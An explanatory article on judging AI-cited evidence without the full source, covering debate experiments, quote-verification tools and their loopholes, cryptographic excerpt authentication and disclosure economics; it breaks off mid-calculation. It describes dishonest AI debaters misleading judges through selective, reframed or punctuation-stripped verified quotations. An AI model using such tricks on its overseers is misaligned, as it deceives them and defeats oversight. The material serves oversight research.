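# Verifying evidence cited by AI systems when judges cannot check the full sources

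## Judging an answer from excerpts someone else chose

People who ask AI systems about long or confidential documents often cannot read the documents themselves. They see an answer and a few quotations that the system provides to support it. Verifying the cited evidence then means judging how far the quotations support the answer without reading the full text. AI safety researchers study this problem because they expect to supervise systems that know more than they do. Courts and auditors that use AI assistants face a more ordinary version of it.

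The *source* is the full document or body of material, and an *excerpt* is a passage that someone picks out of it to show. The *judge* is the person or model that must decide which answer is right without reading the full source. A *verified quotation* is an excerpt that a tool has confirmed appears word for word in the source, a check that covers only the wording.

Take an invented example. A report on a drug trial contains this passage:

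> Patients on the drug had a mean fall in blood pressure of 9 mmHg. Patients on placebo had a mean fall of 8 mmHg. The difference was not statistically significant.

The judge has to decide whether the drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo (a dummy pill). Anyone who reads the whole passage can see that the trial gives no good reason to think so, because patients on placebo improved almost as much and the remaining difference of 1 millimetre of mercury (mmHg) could well be due to chance. An AI system arguing for the drug shows the judge only the first sentence of the passage. That sentence is genuine and accurate, but a judge who does not know how far blood pressure falls on placebo will probably credit the drug with all 9 mmHg. This is *selective disclosure*, in which the system shows only true evidence but selects it to favour one conclusion.

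### Two debaters and a judge

Research on judging answers from excerpts someone else chose grew out of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two systems debate in front of a human judge. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other gets wrong. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper leaves the question of where this claim holds to experiments.

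"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything that bears on the choice. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. A short debate can stand in for it by following one path through the tree, with each side choosing the branch that most damages the other's case.

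The theory behind the proposal treats the judge as a procedure H that must finish in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. An adviser working alone can offer an argument x for an answer to a question q, which lets the judge settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument passes the judge's check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the argument must pass whatever reply y the opponent makes. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, best play on both sides settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists think is far larger than NP and that includes perfect play at board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The notation also assumes that H reads all of q, but in the blood-pressure case q includes the trial report,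 which the judge cannot read.

### The rule for questions too large to show

Irving and colleagues devote one paragraph to questions too large for a judge to view in full, such as one that includes a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the entire internet. They let the debaters reveal small parts of the question during the debate, such as a corner of the photograph or a piece of a web page, on one condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". They add that two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

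For text, the condition means that quotations must be verified, which quotation-matching tools try to do. It doesn't restrict which part of the source a debater reveals. The first experiment in the 2018 paper also let debaters choose what to reveal. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and the judge did not. Each debater named a digit, one of them correctly, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a small image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels, and the debater whose digit it scored higher won. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the one who had named the wrong digit could choose pixels to fool the classifier.

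Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer on 88.9% of images if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and on 74.4% if the liar could change its false answer as pixels were revealed. So the honest debater's choices did a good deal to offset the liar's, and making the liar commit to a claim before the evidence appeared also helped a good deal.

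The remaining errors clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues have a likely explanation. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to blank paper where an 8 would have ink. Honest debaters who quote from documents face the same problem fairly often. If the trial had no placebo group, that would be the most important fact about it, but the report might not contain a sentence that says so.

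### From pixels to stories

In 2018 nobody had AI systems that could argue better than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters a text that the judge cannot see. The debaters' extra knowledge would stand in for superior intelligence. Researchers call this difference in knowledge *information asymmetry*, and judges face it directly when an AI system cites sources they cannot check in full.

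Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, built the version of debate that best fits text. They recruited people, many of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. They randomly assigned one person to be the *honest debater*, who defended the correct answer, and the other to be the *dishonest debater*, who defended an incorrect one. Both wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only after both debaters had submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer and the delay could have revealed who they were.

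A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation from the story. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that they were verbatim. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story per round and would need about 55 rounds to show the judge all of it. The scoring rule discouraged extra rounds. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who already had 80% on the correct answer would need to reach about 83% to offset the penalty for one more round.

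To see what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for one of the two answers and is wrong half the time. The consultant gets twice a debater's space, 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so the judge can see as much of the story per round as in a debate. The judge knows both candidate answers but hears a case for only one. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, and a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Human judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, though the size of that advantage varies a lot between experiments.

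Consultancy is harsher than most real advice. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that sound right. An ordinary assistant may well be correct more than half the time, and nobody has instructed it to defend a falsehood. The 50% rate makes the two conditions comparable, and a consultancy score does not estimate how often real assistants mislead people.

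The stories and questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, most of them science fiction from the Project Gutenberg archive. The texts average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, first read each text in full. Two groups of readers then tried the questions, one with unlimited time and the other with 40 seconds to skim the text or search for a keyword, plus five more seconds to answer. The hard subset, which is half of the total, consists of questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and whose answers the unhurried readers agreed on.

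This design suits the study of excerpts for several reasons. The answers are known, since fresh readers with unlimited time scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard subset. Judges cannot rely on general knowledge to answer questions about invented worlds, and in the experiments of Michael and colleagues they began within five points of an even split in 91% of debates. Pang and colleagues found that choosing the option that shared the most words with the text gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Even a well-chosen line is seldom enough to answer a question. Readers rated 81.3% of the hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, though their ratings agreed poorly, and Michael and colleagues dropped the questions that a sentence or two could answer.

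Stories from Project Gutenberg are an imperfect test of judging from excerpts. The texts are public, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4, which they also tried as a debater, was probably trained on them. This is fine for a debater, which is supposed to know the story, but a model acting as judge might have memorized the ending. Fiction is also an odd proxy for documents such as trial reports and contracts, because it has no confidence intervals and its narrator may be unreliable.

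### Why the judge cannot read the source

In these experiments, only the rules stop the judge from reading the whole story, which would take a person well under an hour. Outside the laboratory, judges face a real obstacle to reading the full source, and which safeguards are possible depends on what that obstacle is.

Sometimes the source is too long for the judge to read in full. If the trial report is 900 pages long and in a public archive, the judge can still open any page. They can look up a quotation, read the paragraphs on either side, read random pages, or give the whole file to another AI system.

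A source may instead be short and closed. Hospital records, trade secrets and sealed court papers often have a *custodian*, a party that holds the source and can answer limited checks on it. A custodian could confirm that a sentence occurs in the trial report, and perhaps disclose the next sentence, while keeping the patients' details private. How useful this is depends on which checks the custodian will answer and whose side it is on, so the drug's manufacturer would be a poor custodian.

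The hardest case is a source that only the debaters had access to, such as a private conversation or a file that has since disappeared. No tool can check a quotation against it, so the condition that Irving and colleagues set for large questions is not met. If one debater invents a placebo figure of 2 mmHg, an honest opponent can deny it, but the judge then has two conflicting assertions about a text that neither debater can produce. If a lone consultant invented the figure, there would be no opponent to deny it. We can infer little about this case from judge accuracy measured with yellow-highlighted quotations.

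### How a genuine excerpt misleads

Even if every excerpt is a verified quotation, a dishonest debater can still mislead the judge, as small changes to the invented trial report show.

The debater can drop a qualifier from a quotation. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo in patients over 70, in an analysis we had not planned in advance." If the debater quotes only "The drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo," the quotation is word for word, but it makes a tentative finding about one group look like a general one. The judge would only need to read the rest of the sentence to correct this impression.

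In the original example, the debater omitted contrary evidence by quoting the first sentence in full and leaving out the next two. All three would have fit, since they total about 160 characters and Michael and colleagues allowed 250. In this case, a judge who asks for the following sentence will find the missing evidence. But contrary evidence could also be in an appendix 60 pages away, where asking for the surrounding lines would not reveal it.

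A debater can also pass off a reported view as the source's own. Suppose the report's introduction reads "Early investigators believed that the drug outperforms placebo," and the debater quotes only the last four words, as a finding of the trial. People are misquoted this way too. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* traces "To hell with the news," a remark often held against the newspaper editor Ben Bradlee. In the fuller record, Bradlee was warning about what happens when a journalist talks like that.

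Quoting two distant passages side by side can suggest a connection that the source doesn't make. For example, a report might say on page 4 that patients on a drug had a mean fall of 9 mmHg, and on page 31, in an account of an earlier pilot study, that "the comparison group had a mean fall of 2 mmHg." If a debater quotes these sentences together, the judge may conclude that the drug outperformed the comparison by 7 mmHg, even if each excerpt is complete and includes its qualifiers. In the interface that Michael and colleagues built, a side panel lists quotations in the order they appear in the story, which helps a judge reconstruct a sequence of events. But the order alone wouldn't show that these two figures are 27 pages apart and come from different studies.

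The last of these methods, *framing*, doesn't require leaving anything out. A debater frames an excerpt by commenting on its meaning or importance, and these comments can go well beyond the excerpt's words. For example, a debater might quote the whole original passage but introduce it as proof that the drug gave the larger reduction, in a trial that was merely too small for the difference to reach statistical significance. The judge can compare this description with the quoted passage, but can't check the claim about the trial's size without the rest of the report.

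In argumentation theory, *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) distinguishes three ways of manipulating what another speaker meant: misquotation, selective quotation, and the neglect of qualifications. Checking that an excerpt matches the source word for word catches only misquotation. A judge also cannot ask for excerpts with their context intact, because every quotation leaves something out. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* therefore reserves the word "contextomy" for quotations whose meaning changes when the context is removed. It adds that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on the surrounding text. By that reasoning, a tight limit on quotation saves the judge time but makes each excerpt easier to abuse.

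Much of the harm comes from what the judge infers, such as a comparison with placebo that the sentence about 9 mmHg doesn't contain. Some evidence suggests that false beliefs formed this way are harder to correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some participants read outright that a son was a suspect in an incident, while others read an account that only implied his guilt. A later correction made participants rely less on the false account, but it worked better on those who had read the explicit version. The difference persisted in a second experiment with a stronger correction. Reynolds (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, describes the same pattern in earlier research and calls the explanations for it speculative. If the pattern carries over to debate, an honest opponent who supplies the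 placebo figure may undo only part of the damage. It may not carry over, because a judge in a debate has the transcript on screen and expects one side to be lying, and neither was obviously true of the participants in these experiments.

Tests of AI systems have mostly examined problems other than misleading excerpts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts as deceptive any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model was pursuing a goal. It sorts such outputs by mechanism into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. Pragmatic distortion means technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. It includes accurate quotes used out of context or in support of a claim that the quoted paper does not bear out. The paper puts "missing context" under omission and "selective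 evidence" under pragmatic distortion, but these categories overlap, and quoting only the sentence about 9 mmHg is plainly both.

Shi and colleagues then reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three cover pragmatic distortion as a secondary subject. Only three of the 50 deal with how models attribute claims to sources, and according to the survey's coding, those three test only for invented or inaccurate citations. A model could therefore pass all three and still quote the trial report the way the dishonest debater did.

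## Checking that a quotation really comes from the source

Irving and colleagues required that nobody be able to lie about the parts of a question they reveal. The obvious way to enforce this for text is to have a program search the source for the quoted words and report whether it found them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues built such a tool for debates between large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the QuALITY stories and, like Michael and colleagues, showed the full text to the debaters but not the judge. Each debater had up to 150 words per round for three rounds.

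### How the matching works

Khan and colleagues told each debater to put a tag at the start and end of any words it took from the story. Once the debater has written its argument, a program copies out the tagged words, puts them in lowercase and strips the punctuation. It does the same to the whole story, then searches the story for the quotation. It labels the quotation verified if it finds an exact match and unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check anything the debater put in quotation marks without the tags.

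The judge reads the argument with these labels attached. Its instructions explain the labels, warn it twice not to trust unverified quotations, and tell it to treat untagged quotations as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, whereas the software of Michael and colleagues used yellow for genuine quotations. Debaters see the labels in later rounds. They are told that the judge will deduct points for unverified quotations and award points for showing that an opponent's quotation is misleading.

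Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adapted this tool for a wider set of tasks. Their program checks whether the tagged text is a substring of the article, meaning an unbroken stretch of its text. Their description doesn't include the step that removes capitals and punctuation, so their check may be stricter. They also renamed the tag from "quote" to "passage", because models asked for quotes often picked out lines spoken by characters in a story, and found nothing to extract from articles without characters. This matters because a character's line gives that character's view, which may be mistaken or a lie.

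### What the tool lets through

The table shows how the tool that Khan and colleagues describe would handle quotations from the invented trial report, in which the difference between the drug (9 mmHg) and placebo (8 mmHg) was not statistically significant. The table's results are inferred from the tool's matching rule, not measured.

| Words the debater tags | Label | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
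| "Patients on the drug had a mean fall in blood pressure of 9 mmHg" | Verified | Misleads, because the placebo figure is missing |
| "Patients on placebo had a mean fall of 2 mmHg" | Unverified | The tool catches an invented figure |
| "The difference was statistically significant" | Unverified | The tool catches the missing "not" |
| "statistically significant" | Verified | Misleads if the debater supplies the rest of the sentence |
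| "a mean fall in blood pressure of 9 mmHg ... not statistically significant" | Unverified | The tool rejects a fair abridgement |
| "Patients on placebo had an average fall of 8 mmHg" | Unverified | The tool rejects a harmless slip |

The tool is good at catching invented quotations. But a debater can still write, in its own words, that the difference was "statistically significant", and the judge will see those two words in green. Neither tool's description sets a minimum length for a quotation.

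A quotation with words cut from the middle fails the check even if the debater marks the cut with an ellipsis, because the program deletes the dots and the words on either side are not next to each other in the report. The debater can avoid this by tagging the two pieces as separate quotations, since each will then pass. The figures from page 4 and page 31 in the earlier example also pass this way, although they came from different studies. The rule therefore penalizes an omission that the debater marks openly but allows one that the debater hides by splitting the quotation.

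A quotation also passes the check if words are cut from either end, and Khan and colleagues' software occasionally makes such cuts itself. When too few of a debater's drafts fit the word limit, the program shortens an overlong one. If the cut falls inside a quotation, the program adds a closing tag so that the checker can still verify what remains. It marks the argument as truncated, but the cut may have removed a qualifier such as "in patients over 70".

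Stripping punctuation creates further openings. Suppose the report includes an interview with an investigator:

> Did only the drug group improve? No, patients on placebo improved.

Because the tool ignores punctuation, a debater could change the meaning of a quotation and still have it verified. If the source says "No, patients on placebo improved", a debater could remove the comma and tag "No patients on placebo improved". If a reviewer asked "The drug outperformed placebo?", a debater could replace the question mark with a full stop and present the question as an assertion. If the report mentions the "improvement" seen by the manufacturer, with quotation marks to show that the word is the manufacturer's, a debater could remove them and present the improvement as the report's own finding. A debater could also change 9.5 to 95 by removing the decimal point.

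A plain substring search can match part of a word. Unless the program matches only whole words, the quotation "effective in patients over 70" would pass against a source that contains "ineffective in patients over 70".

Most of these faults would be easy to fix. The program could keep the punctuation, match whole words only, and show the judge the source's own text at the matching place instead of the debater's copy. These changes would preserve the comma, the decimal point and the "in-". The first row of the table would not change, because the sentence about 9 mmHg already matches the report exactly.

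### How much verified quotations help a judge

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by varying what debaters could write. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, played the debaters and the judge. In one version the debaters could only quote, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they could do both, as in the main experiments. The judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. The order was the same in consultancy. Khan and colleagues conclude that free prose makes lying easier, which helps whoever is defending the wrong answer. They kept free prose in the main experiments because human judges find it more natural to read and because people are likely to use LLMs that way.

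In the quotations-only version, dishonest debaters could still choose any lines they liked, yet they did worse than when they could also explain them. In this setting, then, framing seems to have misled judges more than selection did. But the setting favoured quotation. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous, so the story usually contained good evidence for the honest debater to quote. A debater restricted to quotations would find it harder to show that a trial lacked a placebo group if the report never mentioned it.

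Kenton and colleagues read the ablation as evidence that quote verification, more than argument, drives judge accuracy on these stories. That reading goes slightly too far, because every version with quotations also had the checker, so the ablation can't separate the value of seeing the story's words from the value of knowing they are genuine. There is still good reason to think the checker matters. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

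A separate experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the checker's effect. They took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the labels, either removing the quotation tags or marking verified quotations as unverified, for one side at a time. With their first instructions, the AI judge ignored the labels, and its accuracy stayed about the same whichever side lost its verified status. They then rewrote the instructions to explain the system more fully and told the judge to consider, before deciding, whether verified quotations supported each argument. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

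So a checker helps little unless the judge acts on its results, and an AI judge may need careful instructions to do so. Khan and colleagues report that their AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. But a judge that obeys the labels also repeats the tool's mistakes. In the second half of the experiment, honest debaters lost debates because of a new label, though their words were just as true as before. An honest debater who misquotes "mean" as "average" runs the same risk.

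Of 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly based their decisions on quotations. Khan and colleagues traced the causes of the human judges' wrong verdicts in the final experiment and found that unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to none of the errors in debate and 3% of those in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters rarely misquoted the story. They counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and had no measurable overlap with the story. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations or repeat old ones. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer fakes than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the researchers think accurate quotation is probably one reason it was the more persuasive debater.

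This pattern may not reflect honesty, because the experiment directly rewarded accurate quotation. Khan and colleagues measured a debater's strength by how often it persuaded judges whom they had told to distrust unverified quotations. They also strengthened debaters by having them write up to 32 drafts of an argument. The program labelled the quotations in each draft, and a model that had similar instructions to the judge's and could not see the story then picked the most convincing one. Drafts would tend to lose if their quotations failed the check, or if their quotations were accurate but helped the other side. In consultancy, and in debates where the judge could ask questions, Khan and colleagues also advised the models to choose quotations that supported their own case more than the opposing one, and told them that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

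All of these results come from older models, and a current model may well respect the labels with less prompting. Later work on debate doesn't necessarily hide a text from the judge, so it may not test this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge can reward a stronger model correctly, which is a different problem from trusting excerpts of an unseen document. The judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate condition also sees a critic's stance or argument.

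Kenton and colleagues had already moved in this direction. In six of their nine tasks, the debaters had no private text, so there was nothing for a quotation tool to search. This can make disputes about facts harder to settle. They examined 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and judged that one of the debates could not be settled without verified outside information.

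Kenton and colleagues also doubt that a quotation checker is realistic for supervising systems far more capable than people. Much of such a system's knowledge may not come from any document it could quote. Someone also has to search the source for the quotation. In the experiments, the researchers had the stories on their own computers, but with a confidential report the judge has to trust the result the custodian gives.

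### Authenticating an excerpt from a secret source

A judge can use cryptography to check an excerpt without seeing the rest of the document or trusting whoever supplies it. The basic tool is a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

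A hospital could therefore publish the hash of its trial report on the day it finishes the report. This *hash commitment* doesn't reveal the report, but if the hospital later gives a judge a file, the judge can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Changing even a comma would produce a different hash. On its own, a hash commitment only helps a judge who eventually receives the whole file.

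A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, allows the same check on a single passage. Suppose that the report has eight sentences, p₁ to p₈, and that the three about blood pressure are p₃, p₄ and p₅. The hospital first picks a random number r for each sentence and hashes the two together, so that h₃ = H(r₃, p₃). It then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains:

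```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The hospital publishes only the root. A debater who wants to prove that p₃ is in the report gives the judge the sentence, its random number r₃, and three other hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. These are the siblings of the hashes on the path from p₃ up to the root. The judge then works up the tree:

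1. Hash the sentence with its random number to get h₃.
2. Hash h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Hash h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Hash h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with the published root.

If the debater had changed 9 mmHg to 19, the final result would not match, and the debater could not find other hashes that made it match without breaking the hash function. The judge can therefore accept a proof even from someone with a strong reason to lie. The proofs also stay short for long documents. Doubling the number of passages adds only one hash to a proof, so a report with 1,024 passages needs ten hashes per proof.

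A random number that the judge doesn't know protects each sentence that remains secret. Without it, a judge could guess that p₄ reads "Patients on placebo had a mean fall of N mmHg", hash that sentence for every plausible N, and see which result matched h₄.

The proof also shows where the sentence is in the source. In the steps above, the sibling hash goes on the right, then the left, then the right, and in a tree of this size only the third sentence has that pattern. A judge who receives proofs for two quotations can therefore tell how far apart they are, which a string match doesn't show. For example, the judge would notice if two figures from pages 4 and 31 were presented as adjacent.

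How the hospital divides the report also matters. If each passage is a whole sentence, nobody can authenticate "The drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo" without revealing the rest of the sentence, "in patients over 70, in an analysis we had not planned in advance". Longer passages would preserve more context but expose more confidential material with each quotation.

### Letting the signer limit the extracts

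A digital signature shows who vouches for a document. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An ordinary signature covers the whole document, so removing a single sentence makes it invalid. In 2001 Ron Steinfeld, Laurence Bull and Yuliang Zheng proposed *content extraction signatures*, which let the holder of a signed document pass on part of it with proof that the signer vouched for that part, without going back to the signer. For example, a student could show an employer some grades from a signed transcript and keep their date of birth private.

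The signer can also decide in advance which extracts will be valid. The hospital could specify that p₃ is valid only together with p₄ and p₅. A debater who showed the judge only the 9 mmHg sentence would then have no valid signature for it. This rule directly restricts selective disclosure, which a string match or a plain Merkle proof does not. Cryptographers, however, tend to use "selective disclosure" for something desirable. *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for content extraction signatures* (Bull, Squire and Zheng, 2004) presents these signatures as a means of "selective disclosure of verifiable content", intended partly to let the holder withhold the rest.

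The rule works only if the signer foresees which extracts would mislead. Eight sentences can form 255 different extracts, and the number roughly doubles with each extra sentence, so a signer has to write general rules instead of reviewing every case. Bull and colleagues proposed a hierarchical extraction policy. Even with a well-organized policy, the signer can't anticipate every question an extract might be used to answer, and an extract that is fair evidence about the drug's side effects may be misleading about its benefits.

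The signer also has to be impartial. If the drug's manufacturer signed the report, it could allow p₃ to be extracted on its own and forbid any extract containing p₄. The honest debater could not then authenticate the placebo figure, while the misleading quotation would have a valid signature.

These methods also can't show that the source is reliable. A commitment proves that the text hasn't changed since someone published the root, and a signature proves that a particular signer approved it. If the hospital recorded the blood pressures wrongly, every proof would still be valid. A manufacturer could also invent a report and commit to it, or commit to several versions and later produce whichever suited it best. The judge needs an independent reason to trust the party that made the commitment, and preferably a commitment that predates the dispute.

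An authenticated excerpt may still be unrepresentative of the document. The proof for the 9 mmHg sentence includes h₄, the hash of the placebo sentence, so the judge can tell that another sentence comes next but not what it contains.

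## What a judge can conclude from what was left out

A judge who sees only the sentence about the 9 mmHg fall can still notice that it gives no placebo figure. Most drug trials compare the drug with something, and a manufacturer with an impressive comparison would probably have quoted it, so the omission counts against the drug. How much it counts depends on what the judge knows about the source and about how the adviser picked the excerpt. In the simplest case to analyse, a single adviser wants the judge to reach a particular conclusion and can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

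### Why a sceptical judge might learn everything

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such an adviser may end up revealing everything, including evidence that hurts its case. Economists call this *unravelling*. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) restates the classical set-up, in which the adviser may make any true statement, however vague, and the judge draws conclusions from both what the adviser says and what it leaves out.

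Suppose a hospital is deciding how much of the drug to buy, and it will buy more if it expects a larger benefit over placebo. The manufacturer knows the benefit, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 mmHg. It can show the hospital the verified figure or stay silent.

1. If every manufacturer stayed silent, the hospital would expect the average benefit, 2 mmHg. A manufacturer with a figure of 3 or 4 would sell more by showing it.
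2. Once those manufacturers disclose, silence means a benefit of 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1. A manufacturer with a figure of 2 now does better by showing it.
3. Silence then means 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, so a manufacturer with a figure of 1 discloses too.
4. Only a manufacturer with a figure of 0 has no reason to speak, and the hospital reads silence as 0.

The hospital learns the benefit in every case, even though no rule requires manufacturers to disclose it. This happens because, in any group of manufacturers the hospital can't tell apart, one would sell more by disclosing its benefit.

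This depends on several conditions. The hospital must know that the manufacturer has a figure. The figure must fit into what the manufacturer can show, and showing it must cost little. The manufacturer must benefit from each rise in the hospital's estimate. The hospital must also be as suspicious of silence as the argument requires, and the manufacturer must expect it to be. Most of these conditions may not hold for excerpts from a long source.

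### When the judge doesn't know what evidence exists

In a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye, the adviser may have no evidence, and an adviser who has some can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) groups this model with several later ones as cases where unravelling fails because the judge is unsure how much evidence the adviser has and the adviser can't prove that it has no more.

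In the hospital example, suppose there are ten manufacturers. Five ran trials without a placebo group, so they have no figure to disclose, but their drugs are just as good on average, with a mean benefit of 2 mmHg. The other five have figures of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 mmHg. If the manufacturers with 0 and 1 stay silent, the hospital faces seven silent manufacturers whose benefits average 11/7, or about 1.6 mmHg. That average is higher than 0 or 1, so those two do better by staying silent, but it is lower than 2, so the other three disclose. The process stops there, and the hospital cannot tell the two weakest drugs from the five that have no placebo comparison.

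A judge can infer the most from an omission when they know that the source contains the missing information. If the judge knows that a trial had a placebo group, perhaps from a public register of trials, they have reason to suspect an adviser who leaves out the placebo figure. Without that knowledge, the omission could mean that there was nothing to quote. General knowledge helps with trial reports and audited accounts, because their contents are predictable, but it helps much less with a short story or a folder of emails.

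An adviser who volunteers some unfavourable evidence may still be hiding more. Jiang's main example is a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can cut early weeks from the record and show only recent ones. Jiang finds that some managers nevertheless leave in early losses they could have cut, and that these losses don't lower investors' opinion of the fund. This is because if all the funds with poor records showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a fund with only slightly more losses than gains would do better to show everything. Jiang also describes a 2011 model by Wioletta Dziuda in which some advisers always reveal everything, and a strategic adviser includes unfavourable evidence to pass for one of them. A debater who concedes one contrary passage could be doing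 the same.

### When the judge picks one of two answers

Unravelling also requires that the adviser gain from every improvement in the judge's opinion. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the adviser may lack this incentive when the judge only chooses between two answers.

Suppose again that all the manufacturers have figures, but the hospital now either approves or rejects each drug, and approves it if it expects a benefit of at least 1.5 mmHg. If every manufacturer stays silent, the hospital expects 2 mmHg and approves all the drugs. The manufacturer with a figure of 4 has no reason to disclose it, because approval is the best it can get. Its silence helps the manufacturers with figures of 0 and 1, whose drugs the hospital would reject if it knew the figures. The hospital could instead treat silence as a sign of a poor drug and reject any drug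 without a disclosed figure, in which case the manufacturers with 2, 3 and 4 would disclose. Both patterns are stable, so we can't use the theory to predict which one a judge will face.

Judges in debate experiments usually have to choose between two answers. Michael and colleagues also asked judges for a probability. This could restore some of the pressure to disclose, provided the debater's reward rises with the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer.

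A judge who wants to assume the worst about an omission may not know which conclusion is the worst. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist incumbent seeking re-election who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better, and can either prove which it is or say nothing. Voters get a payoff of 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent is silent and voters think each challenger is equally likely to be the right one, either challenger is worth only 0.5 to them, so they keep the incumbent. They could extract the truth by treating silence as strong evidence for one challenger, such as the left-wing one. But the incumbent wants to stay silent in both cases, so voters have no good reason to read silence that way. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules out such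 readings. By the same reasoning, silence is evidence against an answer only if an adviser would be more likely to stay silent when the answer is false than when it is true.

Some advisers never gain from revealing everything. Ali and colleagues give the example of a customer dealing with a monopoly insurer. If she proves exactly how risky she is, the insurer can offer a contract that she is barely willing to accept. They show that under conditions like these, almost any amount of disclosure can be stable, from none to all. Debaters are seldom in this position because they want a definite verdict, but a custodian with its own interests might be.

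### Three passages out of twenty

Suppose the judge knows that a source has 20 passages bearing on whether answer A is true, but can see only a few of them. If A is true, each passage has a 70% chance of favouring A, independently of the others. If A is false, the chance is 30%. Before seeing any passages, the judge gives A a probability of 50%.

First suppose someone draws three passages at random and all three favour A. Each is 0.7/0.3 times as likely if A is true as if it is false, so together they are (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 times as likely. The judge should now be about 93% confident in A.

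Now suppose that an adviser who is arguing for A has read all 20 passages and picks three that favour it. The judge should ask how often such an adviser could find three. If A is true, it almost always could. If A is false, the source will still contain six favourable passages on average, and the chance of at least three is

1 − 0.7²⁰ − 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ − 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.96.

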